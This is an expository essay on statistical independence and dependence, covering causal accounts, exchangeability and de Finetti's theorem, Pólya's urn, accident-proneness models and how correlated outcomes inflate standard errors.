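Selection can also create dependence between causally unconnected quantities. In Papineau's example, being overweight and being anxious both raise blood pressure. Suppose that half of all adults are overweight, half are anxious, the two conditions are independent, and anybody with either has high blood pressure. A clinic that treats high blood pressure will then draw its patients from three-quarters of the population. Two-thirds of these patients are overweight and two-thirds are anxious. If the conditions were independent among them, 44% would have both, but only 33% actually do. Any patient who isn't overweight must be anxious.

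A researcher who collected data only at the clinic would find a strong connection between weight and anxiety that doesn't exist in the population. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland thinks researchers should consider this possibility in every study of people, because they see only those who ended up in the study (Greenland, 2021, *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics*).

### Does causation explain independence or presuppose it?

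Papineau responds to the exceptions by limiting Reichenbach's Principle to quantities that arise from a particular kind of structure. He goes on to propose that causation consists of such structures. For the blood pressure example, let W stand for weight, A for anxiety and H for blood pressure:

W = k

A = m

H = aW + bA + n

Here a and b are fixed numbers, and k, m and n are noise terms, which stand for all the detail the model leaves out. The equations are deterministic, so a person's noise terms fix that person's weight, anxiety and blood pressure exactly. The noise varies from person to person, and Papineau requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. One quantity causes another if it comes earlier in a structure like this and feeds into the other, directly or through other quantities.

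Reichenbach's Principle then follows mathematically. Weight depends only on k and anxiety only on m, so if k and m are independent, weight and anxiety are independent too. Weight and blood pressure can be correlated because both depend on k.

The noise terms also distinguish causes from effects. You can rearrange the equations so that blood pressure comes first and weight depends on it:

H = (ak + bm + n)

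W = H/a − (bm + n)/a

The new noise terms, in brackets, both include m and n, so they aren't independent, and Papineau concludes that this isn't the causal order. The test can fail if, for example, all the noise follows bell curves, because some rearrangements then have independent noise even though their order is wrong. Papineau accepts that such structures exist and would exclude them on other grounds, for instance because they stop working when somebody adds further quantities.

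The exceptions to the principle fall outside these structures. An equation for London bread prices links one year's price to the next, and doesn't describe how the features of a single year depend on each other. In the blood pressure clinic, selecting the patients makes k and m dependent without changing the equations.

This account explains how causes and correlations fit together, but it is circular as a justification for assuming independence. Suppose an engineer treats the failures of two machines as independent because neither machine is causally linked to the other. If "no causal link" means that the failures come from separate, independent noise terms, the engineer has assumed that the noise is independent in order to conclude that the failures are. The derivation does still reduce many assumptions about machines, patients and prices to one assumption about small-scale noise.

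One of Papineau's two reasons to believe that assumption comes from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of heat by the motion of particles. In the 2025 paper, he notes that physicists in this field also combine deterministic equations with independent starting conditions at the microscopic scale. Since the processes they explain are found everywhere, he infers that structures with independent noise probably are too. This is evidence that the assumption works, but it doesn't explain why.

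His other reason comes from an earlier and longer draft, *The Causal Structure of Reality* (Papineau, 2021), which traces the noise to quantum events. When a quantum system interacts with its large-scale surroundings, one of several possible results appears. Papineau says these results are independent because the processes behind them are usually unconnected. This resembles the engineer's inference from a lack of connection, but the inference isn't needed here, because quantum mechanics, a well-tested theory, already includes the product rule for measurements on particles that aren't entangled. The weaker step is the claim that everyday noise, such as the variation in a croupier's arm, gets its independence from quantum events.

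In *Causation and Independence*, Hausman (2010) distinguishes causes from effects by holding that the effects of a common cause are connected, whereas the causes of a given effect are independent. Spohn, in *Stochastic Independence, Causal Independence, and Shieldability*, defines causal independence in terms of conditional probabilistic independence. If Spohn is right, causal independence is a pattern in the probabilities, so it can't be a separate reason for believing that they obey the product rule.

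In practice, though, people learn about causal links from more than frequencies. The engineer can see from a wiring diagram that the two machines have separate power supplies. That is evidence about whether their failures will be correlated, even if philosophers disagree about what causation is.

### Causal links that do no harm

Cournot's condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because some causally linked events are still independent. One of Papineau's examples, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is Sonin's three-coin example with a bell in place of the third coin. The bell rings when two fair coins match. Each coin helps to cause the ringing, but knowing how one coin landed doesn't help to predict it.

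In another example, from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills directly raise the risk of blood clots but also prevent pregnancies, which can cause clots. If the two effects cancelled out exactly, women who took the pill would get clots as often as women who didn't. Papineau calls such a balance an "unlucky freak" and thinks researchers can usually assume that causally linked quantities are correlated.

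Strevens describes a way for linked events to remain independent without relying on an exact balance. For example, two people toss coins that collide in mid-air. Each coin changes the other's spin, so the launch of either coin affects both results. Strevens argues that the results will still normally be independent, or very nearly so.

Microconstancy explains why the results of two coin tosses can be independent even when the coins collide. On a graph with one coin's spin on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the thin strips for heads and tails cross to form a fine patchwork of the four possible results. If the coins don't collide, any smooth spread of launches covers all four results about equally, as it does for successive tosses of one coin. A collision stretches and slants the patchwork, but each result still gets about a quarter of the launches as long as the patches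 stay small compared with the spread of launches.

The danger is a collision that squeezes different pairs of spins together. Strevens considers collisions after which each coin's spin is a weighted sum of the two earlier spins. If the coins had spins u and v, they now have spins

au + bv and hu + gv.

Ignoring its sign, ag − bh is the factor by which the collision multiplies areas on the graph. If it is 1 or more, the collision doesn't shrink areas, and the spins remain independent. If it is close to 0, the collision squeezes the possible pairs of spins almost onto a line, so either spin nearly determines the other.

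Timing matters as well, because a coin keeps the turns it made before the collision. Consider an extreme case in which both coins leave the collision with the average of their two spins, so that ag − bh is 0. Suppose that both start heads up and stay in the air for half a second, and that their launch spins are independent, with an average of 40 turns a second and a standard deviation of 2. If the results were independent, the coins would show the same face half the time:

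| Share of the flight before the collision | Probability that the coins match |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 50.002% |

When the coins meet halfway, they spin at exactly the same rate for the rest of the flight, but the results are still almost independent. By the time they meet, one coin has typically made about 0.7 of a turn more than the other, which is enough to put them in different strips about half the time. It would take more than half a billion pairs of tosses just to bring the standard error down to the size of the remaining dependence.

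The colliding coins share causes, yet their outcomes are very nearly uncorrelated across a wide range of spins and collisions. Papineau is therefore too quick to treat uncorrelated effects of a shared cause as flukes. Strevens uses the coins to defend models in which scientists treat events as independent despite known interactions. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas this way, even though the molecules collide constantly.

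The defence works only where small differences in the causes switch the outcome back and forth. It fails for a fire that spreads to the house next door, because more heat makes the second house steadily more likely to catch fire. Learning that the first house burned should therefore raise the probability for the second.

### Independence as a judgement

Someone who thinks that probabilities express information might look for a justification in the theory of rational belief instead. Bayesian decision theorists show that if your preferences among bets meet certain requirements, you act as if you had probabilities for the events you are betting on. Mongin criticises them for saying almost nothing about independence. Savage noticed the omission in his own theory, in which a person ranks events by how likely they seem, and called it "surprising and unfortunate". Later theorists added independence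 to such rankings, but according to Mongin nobody had defined it in terms of preferences, the starting point of Savage's theory.

The requirements rightly omit independence, because they are supposed to apply to every rational person, and a rational person needn't regard any particular events as independent. Ben, for example, suspected that his coin had two heads, so he was right to treat the tosses as dependent. Mongin's theorem therefore uses one set of conditions to give the corn producer probabilities for the weather and for demand, and an additional condition to make weather and demand independent.

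The additional condition is that learning the weather never changes how the producer ranks bets on demand. Suppose the producer thinks demand will probably be high if the weather is good and low if it is bad. The condition then fails, because the producer would rather bet on high demand after learning that the weather will be good, and on low demand after learning that it will be bad. Mongin also shows that, given the other conditions, if news about the weather never affects bets on demand, then news about demand can't affect bets on the weather.

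Mongin notes that the producer's beliefs about causes are irrelevant to the theorem, but Greenland considers causes essential. He argues that unless somebody has physically blocked the influences that could link the outcomes, independence is a subjective assumption that takes detailed knowledge of the situation to defend.

### More assumptions than data

Why not let the data decide? Consider ten outcomes, each of which either happens or doesn't. They can form 1,024 different sequences. Without any assumptions, you need a probability for each sequence, and because the probabilities add up to 1, you can choose 1,023 of them freely. If the outcomes are mutually independent, you need only ten numbers, one for each outcome. The assumption of independence therefore does the work of 1,013 separate constraints, which are the equations in the definition of mutual independence. For N outcomes the number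 is

2ᴺ − N − 1,

which is more than a billion when N is 30.

One run of ten coin tosses produces only one of the 1,024 possible sequences, so it provides very little evidence about the probabilities of the others. Repeating the run thousands of times would help, but the usual methods for analysing those repetitions assume that the runs are independent of each other. Statistical tests can't show that the tosses are independent, because they detect only the kinds of dependence they check for, as is also true when they are used on random number generators.

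Greenland makes the same argument with a different count. He starts from exchangeability and counts one constraint for each way of reordering the outcomes, which gives 3,628,799 constraints for ten outcomes. This is too many, because you can produce any order by repeatedly swapping neighbours. If the nine swaps of neighbours make no difference, no other reordering can either. It is fairer to count free numbers. When order doesn't matter, you need only the probability of each total from 0 to 10, which leaves ten free numbers and 1,013 constraints, the same as for mutual independence. Greenland's conclusion still holds, since ten results can't support 1,013 constraints either.

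### Making events independent by design

Greenland concludes that only a physical act can justify the whole set of constraints. His example is a coin toss in which the person throws the coin against a wall and steps back before it bounces, so even a skilled magician can't control how it lands.

Greenland slightly overstates the case when he says that blocking every causal influence provides a deductive justification for assuming independence. The wall keeps the magician's skill from affecting the result, but you also need to assume that whatever still affects one toss varies independently of whatever affects the next. Greenland adds that the mechanism has to stay the same from toss to toss. A physical design has the advantage of replacing 1,013 constraints on probabilities with a few claims about a device that people can inspect.

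Distance, like a wall, can prevent signals from passing between two events, as it does in a Bell test. Most physical separation protects less well because it blocks only some influences. Putting two machines in different buildings stops a fire in one from reaching the other, but a heatwave can still affect both.

Randomisation breaks links that would otherwise exist. In one of Papineau's examples, wealthy parents are more likely to choose well-funded schools, and their children have other advantages in exams. Comparing exam results therefore gives a misleading picture of what the schools achieve. If a lottery assigned the children to schools, a child's school would be independent of wealth and of every other fact about the child that existed beforehand, including facts nobody had thought to measure.

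Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the groups will be alike. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2013) discusses an example that Greenland published in 1990, the smallest possible controlled trial. A coin decides which of two patients gets a treatment. Suppose only one of them smokes. Each patient has a 1/2 chance of getting the treatment, so the treatment is independent of smoking. But however the coin lands, one group will be all smokers and the other all non-smokers, so nobody can tell the effect of the treatment from the effect of smoking.

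Larger groups make a serious imbalance less likely. If half of 100 patients smoke and the researchers randomly choose 50 of the patients for treatment, there is a 7% chance that the smokers will be split 30 to 20 or worse between the two groups. With 1,000 patients, the chance of a split of 300 to 200 or worse is less than one in a billion. Independence is a property of the procedure that assigns the patients, and it makes the groups reliably similar only when the numbers are large.

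Randomisation also doesn't make everything else in the analysis independent. Researchers often analyse trials with a logit model, a formula for how the probability of a yes-or-no result, such as recovery, depends on the treatment and on facts about the patient. The model includes a hidden term for each patient. It assumes that these terms are independent of the recorded facts and of one another, and that they all follow the same bell-like distribution. *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008) points out that randomisation makes the treatment independent of these terms if they exist, but doesn't ensure that they exist or that the other assumptions are true. For example, patients on the same ward may infect one another, which would make their recoveries dependent even though the treatment was assigned at random.

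Randomisation can also fail because somebody carries it out badly. On 1 December 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US government held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft men in 1970. Officials put 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, into a container and drew them one at a time. Men born on the first date drawn got draft number 1 and would be called up first. If the procedure had worked, draft numbers would have been independent of when in the year men were born, and the average number for each month would have been close to 183.5.

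The average draft number was 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December ones. The December average was more than three standard errors below the average expected from a fair draw. The correlation between a birthday's position in the year and its draft number was −0.23, and a fair draw would produce a correlation that far from zero only about once or twice in 100,000 lotteries. The government eventually called up men with numbers as high as 195, which covered 26 of the 31 December birthdays but only 14 of the 31 January ones.

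This happened because officials filled the container month by month and mixed the capsules as they went, so the January capsules got the most mixing and the December capsules the least. Many of the late-year capsules stayed near the top, where people reached first. Each draw looked haphazard, and nobody watching could have confidently predicted the next date, but the mixing hadn't removed the link between the calendar and the order of the draw.

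For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials used two drums, one for birthdays and one for draft numbers, and paired them by drawing from both at once. Statisticians had also used tables of random numbers to decide the order in which the capsules went into each drum. Even if one drum had stayed in calendar or numerical order, a random order in the other would have made the draft numbers independent of the birthdays.

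## An unknown but fixed state makes trials informative about one another

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A head is nine times as likely if the coin favours heads, so after one head the probability that it does rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the next toss lands heads is then

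0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Like the tosses of Ben's possibly two-headed coin, these trials are independent given the bias but dependent for anyone who doesn't know it. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but it is evidence about the second because both depend on the same hidden state. A hidden state is a fact that affects the outcomes but that the observer doesn't know.

A tail cancels the evidence from a head, so after one of each the probability of heads on the next toss is back to 0.5. After two heads it is 0.89. In a long series the observer becomes nearly certain which way the coin leans. Further tosses then add almost no information about the coin, so they are nearly independent for the observer too.

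All this depends on using the same coin throughout. If somebody picks a new coin for every toss, and half the coins favour heads, then each toss has a 0.5 probability of heads whatever the others showed, and the tosses are independent even though nobody knows the bias of any coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses then has a standard deviation of 5, as with fair coins, compared with 40 for a single coin. De Finetti, quoted in Entropic Thoughts' *The Hypothesis of the Fair Coin*, similarly argues that a suspicious run of heads is less reason to expect more heads if the coin changes at every toss, and less still if the events are as different as bingo numbers and car number plates.

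### When the order doesn't matter

To someone who doesn't know the bias, the sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have a probability of 0.045. Outcomes are exchangeable for someone who judges that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. I.i.d. trials are always exchangeable, but exchangeable trials can be dependent, as these tosses are.

De Finetti presented the idea at a congress in Bologna in 1928, in a paper that Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated as *The characteristic function of a random phenomenon*. He thought the judgement reasonable for a coin that somebody always throws in the same way, even if the coin may be faulty. It isn't reasonable for shots at a target, because the shooter improves with practice and then tires. It also isn't reasonable for rainy days, which come in spells, or for the days a neighbour shaves, which come at fairly regular intervals.

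De Finetti's theorem concerns an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes that is exchangeable however many of them you consider. For any such sequence there is a probability distribution F over the numbers p from 0 to 1, such that every particular series of n outcomes with k heads has the probability

∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p).

The expression pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the series for independent tosses of a coin with bias p, and the integral averages it over the possible biases. So anyone who judges the sequence exchangeable assigns the same probabilities as someone who draws a coin from a bag of coins with various biases and then makes independent tosses of it. F describes the mix of coins in the bag. In the opening example, half the coins have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1.

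The tosses are independent only if all the coins in the bag have the same bias. Anyone who judges a long series of tosses to be both exchangeable and independent is therefore claiming to be certain of the bias. Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a person who assumes that a coin is fair and then sees 50 heads in a row. If that person has no doubt that the coin is fair, they must still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss.

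The theorem was important to de Finetti because he denied that coins have probabilities of their own, and so he rejected statisticians' usual description of tosses as independent with an unknown probability of heads. The theorem lets a subjectivist replace that description with the judgement that the order of the observable results doesn't matter. Then p is the long-run share of heads, and F represents somebody's opinion about that share. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with connecting frequencies and degrees of belief.

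Many statisticians who use the theorem don't read it this way. Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2007), in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, call it a misinterpretation to treat the theorem as a way of updating opinions about the "true probability" of i.i.d. events. They see it as a method for forecasting the next result from the earlier ones. But both readings give the same forecasts. The theorem shows that a forecaster doesn't need to assume that chances exist, but it doesn't show that there are none.

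Exchangeability leads people to expect future frequencies like the past ones only if their starting opinion doesn't rule those frequencies out. Suppose somebody is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 90% or 10%, thinks the two equally likely, and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Equal numbers of heads and tails favour neither possibility, so this person still thinks them equally likely and expects the next 1,000 tosses to give either about 900 heads or about 100.

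Capotorti and colleagues apply exchangeability to the diagnosis of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Three radiologists read the same X-ray without knowing each other's verdicts, and a diagnosis requires at least two positive verdicts. Earlier researchers had treated the verdicts as independent given whether the patient was ill. But one positive verdict is some evidence that the shadow on the film is easy to see, which makes the other radiologists more likely to report it too. Suppose that each radiologist detects 80% of real cases. If their verdicts on sick patients are independent, the majority detects 89.6%. If instead 60% of cases are obvious to all three, and each radiologist has an even chance of detecting any of the others, the majority detects only 80%, the same as one radiologist alone. Capotorti and colleagues therefore assume only that the verdicts are exchangeable given the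 patient's condition, and calculate a range for the majority's accuracy instead of a single figure.

Sometimes outcomes are exchangeable only within groups. In an answer on a statistics forum, Halvorsen gives the example of students from two universities, whose results may be exchangeable within each university but not between them. The same goes for coin flips by people who wobble the coin to different degrees.

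### Short sequences

Real sequences of coin tosses are finite, and for finite sequences the theorem can fail. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one black ball, and both are drawn in turn. Red then black and black then red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. Two reds and two blacks are both impossible. In a mixture of independent draws, where p is the probability of red, two reds are impossible only if p is certain to be 0, and two blacks only if p is certain to be 1. No mixture can satisfy both conditions.

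When trials share a fixed but unknown bias, a success can raise the probability of further successes but never lower it. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but each ace dealt makes further aces less likely.

The theorem still holds approximately for a short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that for the first k outcomes of an exchangeable sequence of n, each with c possible values, some mixture of independent trials gives every event a probability within 2ck/n of the true one. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) states the result in this form. For ten draws from an urn of 10,000 red and black balls, the error is at most 0.4 percentage points. For ten draws from an urn of 20, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative.

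There is also an exact version for finite sequences. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) cites a proof that any finite set of exchangeable events is equivalent to drawing balls without replacement from an urn whose contents may be uncertain. Once you know how many successes there are in total, every order is equally likely. When the urn is so large that removing a few balls makes no difference, it becomes de Finetti's bag of coins.

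### The rule of succession

Suppose someone has a uniform prior, meaning they consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. You can picture the bias as a marker placed at random on a line one unit long. Each toss is a dart that lands at random on the line and counts as heads if it lands to the left of the marker.

After n darts, k of them to the left, there are n + 1 points on the line including the marker, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. The next dart is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, because random points are equally likely to fall in any order. There are k + 1 gaps to the left of the marker, so the probability that the next toss lands heads is

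(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The theorem's integral gives the same answer. With a uniform prior, a particular series of n tosses with k heads has the probability

∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

With one more head, this probability becomes (k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing it by the original probability gives (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession. It gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of landing heads after one head in one toss, and 11/12 after ten heads in ten tosses. Laplace used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should give far higher odds.

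De Finetti complained that people often abused the rule, which he said is "valid only in this very special case" of a uniform prior. It works poorly for ordinary coins. Someone who is as confident that a coin is fair as if they had already seen it give 500 heads and 500 tails will raise their probability of heads to only 510/1,010, or 50.5%, after ten heads in a row.

The darts also show how many heads to expect. The marker is equally likely to be in any position among the n + 1 points, so every number of heads from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). For 100 tosses there are 101 equally likely totals, and their standard deviation is

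√((101² − 1)/12) = √850 ≈ 29.

For a coin known to be fair it is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. Both observers give heads a probability of 1/2 on any single toss, but they should expect very different totals:

| | Coin known to be fair | Every bias equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of heads in 100 tosses | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 29 |
| Probability of 40 to 60 heads | 96% | 21% |
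| Probability that the first ten tosses are all heads | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

The tosses themselves contribute only about 17 of the variance of 850. The other 833 comes from not knowing the bias, and a longer series doesn't average this out. In 10,000 tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of half a percentage point for the fair coin and still almost 29 points for the one with unknown bias. An insurer who treats claims as independent when they all depend on one unknown rate will likewise be far too confident about the total.

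### Pólya's urn

In 1923 F. Eggenberger and George Pólya described an urn in which each draw changes the chances for the next. In a simple version, the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back and add another of the same colour, so drawing red makes red more likely on later draws.

After n draws, k of them red, the urn contains k + 1 red balls out of n + 2. The next draw is therefore red with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), exactly as in the rule of succession. Because this holds at every step, every series of colours has the same probability as the corresponding series of heads and tails. Red, red, black has a probability of

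1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12,

and red, black, red has 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The draws are exchangeable, although each one physically affects all those that follow. The number of reds in 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 29 too.

It's surprising that the two processes match, because the urn has no hidden bias and is known to start with one ball of each colour. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share of red less, and the share settles towards a limit. The limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and early draws have most of the influence on it. Somebody who sees only the list of colours, even an infinitely long one, cannot tell whether the limit was fixed before the first draw or produced by the draws themselves.

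You could tell the urn from the coin by interfering. Adding a red ball to the urn by hand makes red more likely on later draws, but placing the coin heads up by hand doesn't affect its later tosses. The same sequences of results can therefore come from outcomes that influence one another or from outcomes that don't.

### Accidents in a shell factory

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, considered three explanations for why a few workers have most of the accidents. Accidents might be pure chance, with the same constant risk for everyone. Some people might be more liable to accidents than others from the start, which later writers called accident-proneness. Or having one accident might change a worker's risk of another, for example by making her nervous. Statisticians call this last possibility contagion,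 by analogy with the way one case of an infectious disease in a household can lead to the next.

If accidents are independent and everyone has the same constant risk, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution. The proportion of people with k accidents is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, where λ is the average number per person. To model unequal liability, Greenwood and Yule gave each person her own λ and assumed these values follow a lopsided curve, now called a gamma distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. They chose it for convenience and admitted that nothing in the evidence favoured it over other lopsided curves.

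One of their sets of data covers 647 women who worked on six-inch explosive shells for five weeks:

| Accidents | Women | Expected from pure chance | Expected from unequal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

If accidents were pure chance, fewer women would have had none and far fewer would have had three or more. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its average, but here the average is 0.47 and the variance is 0.69. A model in which the women differ in their liability to accidents fits well, and the same kind of model also fit reasonably well across 14 sets of factory data.

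Greenwood and Yule couldn't test contagion as well as unequal liability because their solution to the general equations was too laborious to use. A rough substitute, in which the first accident changes the risk of later ones, fitted the data on shell workers somewhat less well, but not badly enough to be rejected. They thought that unequal liability and contagion would both contribute to real accidents.

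In 1943 the mathematician William Feller pointed out that the curve Greenwood and Yule had derived from unequal liability is the same one Eggenberger and Pólya had derived from their urn, when the draws are many and the coloured balls that represent accidents are rare. Unequal liability and contagion therefore predict the same number of women in every row of the table, so a better test of contagion wouldn't have settled the matter. A good fit to the curve shows that the pure-chance model is wrong, but doesn't identify the reason.

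Feller's point applies to more than two explanations. Rockhold and Kilpatrick describe a second kind of contagion that also leads to the same curve, in which each event raises the risk and nothing ever lowers it. Kemp and Kemp (2005), in *Accident Proneness*, review five competing models of accidents, several of which can produce the same distributions. They conclude that attempts to identify the right one in order to prevent accidents have "proved largely ineffective".

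The cause may not matter for forecasting. With the averages and variances above, a woman who had k accidents in the first five weeks should expect about (k + 0.96)/3.06 in the next five, a formula very like the rule of succession. A woman with no accidents should expect 0.31, and a woman with three should expect 1.29. The 68 women who had two or more accidents made up 11% of the workforce and had 56% of the accidents. But an employer who transferred them all to safer work could expect to prevent only about 25% of the next period's accidents, because many of the 68 had been unlucky.

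### What further records can show

The accident dates contain information that the totals leave out. If each woman's liability is constant, each of her accidents is equally likely to fall in the first or second half of the period. Among women with exactly two accidents, about a quarter should have had both in the first half, about a quarter both in the second, and the rest one in each. This holds however much liability differs between women. It is a case of a theorem that Bates and Neyman (1952) proved in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*.

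If each accident raises the risk of another and nothing lowers it, accidents should become more frequent over time. Fitting a model of this contagion to the shell workers puts about 55% of accidents in the second half of the five weeks, or about 165 of the women's 301 accidents instead of about 150. That difference is only 1.7 standard errors, so even if every accident's date had been recorded, five weeks of data from one factory would have been too little to decide the question. An increase in the second half could also have another cause, such as faster production.

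Dates don't help at all if contagion and experience balance. Pfeifer, in *Pólya-Lundberg Process*, describes a continuous version of Pólya's urn in which a person who has had n accidents by time t has the risk

λ(1 + αn)/(1 + αλt),

where α measures the strength of the contagion. Each accident raises the risk, while the passage of time lowers it, as it might for a worker who is learning the job. The two effects balance so exactly that the process is identical, dates included, to one in which everybody has a fixed liability drawn from a gamma distribution. *A class of non-identifiable stochastic models* (1977) makes the more general point that under fairly mild conditions, if a person's accidents fall at effectively random times, the record will look as if that person had a constant rate of their own.

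It would be a remarkable coincidence if the effects of past accidents and experience balanced exactly. *True or False Contagion*, the second part of Bates and Neyman's study, examines a slightly more general model in which both affect the risk. When the two effects don't balance, enough dated records can reveal the contagion, but if they nearly balance, detecting it would take an enormous number of accidents.

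Records of different kinds of accident may also help. Bates and Neyman wanted to know whether minor accidents could identify people who shouldn't do very dangerous jobs, such as flying aeroplanes, in which "the first accident observed is frequently also the last". They assumed that a person's rates of minor and severe accidents are in a fixed proportion. Under that assumption, the total number of minor accidents is as informative about the risk of severe ones as the separate counts of each kind, so no kind needs more weight than another. They had no data on severe accidents to test this directly, but the model fitted several sets of data on other accidents. A correlation between accidents at home and at work would be easier to explain by proneness than by contagion, though an injury at home could make someone clumsier at work.

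Another approach is to measure the hidden state. *Covariate Models for Accident Data* (MacKenzie, 1985) uses models that include covariates, which are recorded facts about each person or their circumstances. If the women's ages, hours and machines accounted for the excess of women with several accidents, little of that excess would be left to attribute to contagion. Such facts can also show whether unequal liability comes from the workers themselves. A careful woman at a badly guarded machine has a high liability in Greenwood and Yule's sense, but transferring her would only pass the risk to her replacement.

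The most direct test is to intervene, as with the urn. Suppose the managers of the shell factory had used guards to prevent every accident for five weeks, then removed the guards. If the women differed only in fixed liability, we should expect about 301 accidents in the next five weeks, the same as if the guards had never been used. Under Pfeifer's form of contagion, we should expect about 203, because every woman would have five weeks' experience and no accidents.

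## A changing state makes successive outcomes dependent

A hidden state can change between outcomes. Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. They toss one out of sight and call out the result. Before each new toss, there is a 10% chance that they swap coins. The observer hears the results but never learns which coin is in use.

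The sequence of coins is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next coin depend only on the present one. The coins and the results together form a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state (here, the coin) follows a Markov chain and each outcome depends only on the current state. The outcomes are independent given the states, but dependent for anyone who doesn't know the states. The same model could describe a basketball player who has good and bad spells.

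Both coins are equally likely at the start, so one head again raises the probability that the coin in use favours heads to 0.9. Allowing for a swap, the coin for the next toss favours heads with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and that toss lands heads with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or 0.756.

The results alone are not a Markov chain, because the probability of the next result depends on earlier results as well as the latest one. The probability of another head is 0.80 after two heads in a row, but 0.60 after a tail and then a head. The results are not exchangeable either. HHT has a probability of 0.074 and HTH 0.048, whereas both had a probability of 0.045 when the same coin was used throughout.

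A result becomes less useful for predicting tosses further ahead. A head raises the probability of a head on the next toss by 26 percentage points, but ten tosses later by only 3. The number of heads in 100 tosses has a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 40 if the coin never changes and 5 if somebody picks a coin afresh for every toss. Over 10,000 tosses the swaps largely average out, and the share of heads has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 40 if the coin never changes.

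### How much dependence inflates the standard error

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give an example in which the state is visible. Probation officers supervise offenders in the community and cite those who break the rules. Suppose that issuing a citation puts an officer in a stricter frame of mind, so that the chance of a citation is 0.50 if the previous case ended in one and 0.10 if it didn't. In the long run, one case in six leads to a citation.

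A researcher looks at 100 cases and finds 17 citations. The usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.17 × 0.83/100) = 0.038,

but it assumes that the cases are independent. Berk and Freedman simulated the process and found that the correct figure is 0.058, about 50% larger.

You can also derive the increase. For a long series of n outcomes, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is

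(σ²/n)(1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between adjacent outcomes, ρ₂ the correlation between outcomes two places apart, and so on. The 2s are there because each outcome has a neighbour on either side at every distance. If the outcomes are independent, all the correlations are zero and the usual formula is right.

In the probation example, a citation raises the chance of a citation in the next case from 1/6 to 1/2, an increase of 1/3. For the case after that, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, an increase of 2/15, which is 0.4 times as large. Every further step multiplies the effect by 0.4, the difference between 0.50 and 0.10. Call this number r. The correlations are then r, r², r³ and so on, and the expression in brackets becomes

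1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = 1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

With r = 0.4, this is 2.33. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.53, the square root of 2.33, which agrees with the simulation. The 100 cases contain roughly as much information about the citation rate as 43 independent ones.

Researchers commonly treat a difference of two standard errors as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. The usual standard error assumes that outcomes are independent. If successive outcomes have a correlation of r = 0.4, researchers would need a difference of three of the usual standard errors. If they kept using two, they would find a difference about 20% of the time when none exists. Negative dependence would make them miss real differences instead, because the usual standard error is then too large. With r = −0.4, the correct one is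 35% smaller.

### Dependence that is hard to see

In Berk and Freedman's second version, the officer thinks back over the last four cases and judges the present one by whichever seems most similar. The chance of a citation is 0.50 if that earlier case ended in a citation and 0.10 if it didn't. The simulation picks the earlier case at random from the four. The correct standard error is now 0.062, slightly larger than in the first version, yet the correlation between adjacent cases is only about 0.12. A researcher who put this correlation into the formula (1 + r)/(1 − r) would raise the standard error only from 0.038 to 0.042. The correction is too small because the formula is meant for correlations that die away quickly, and here cases two, three and four places apart are as strongly correlated as adjacent ones.

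The problem gets worse if the officer has a longer memory:

| Earlier cases the officer might think of | Correlation between adjacent cases | Correct standard error divided by the usual one | Cases needed to detect the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.53 | about 60 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.62 | about 400 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 1.66 | about 29,000 |

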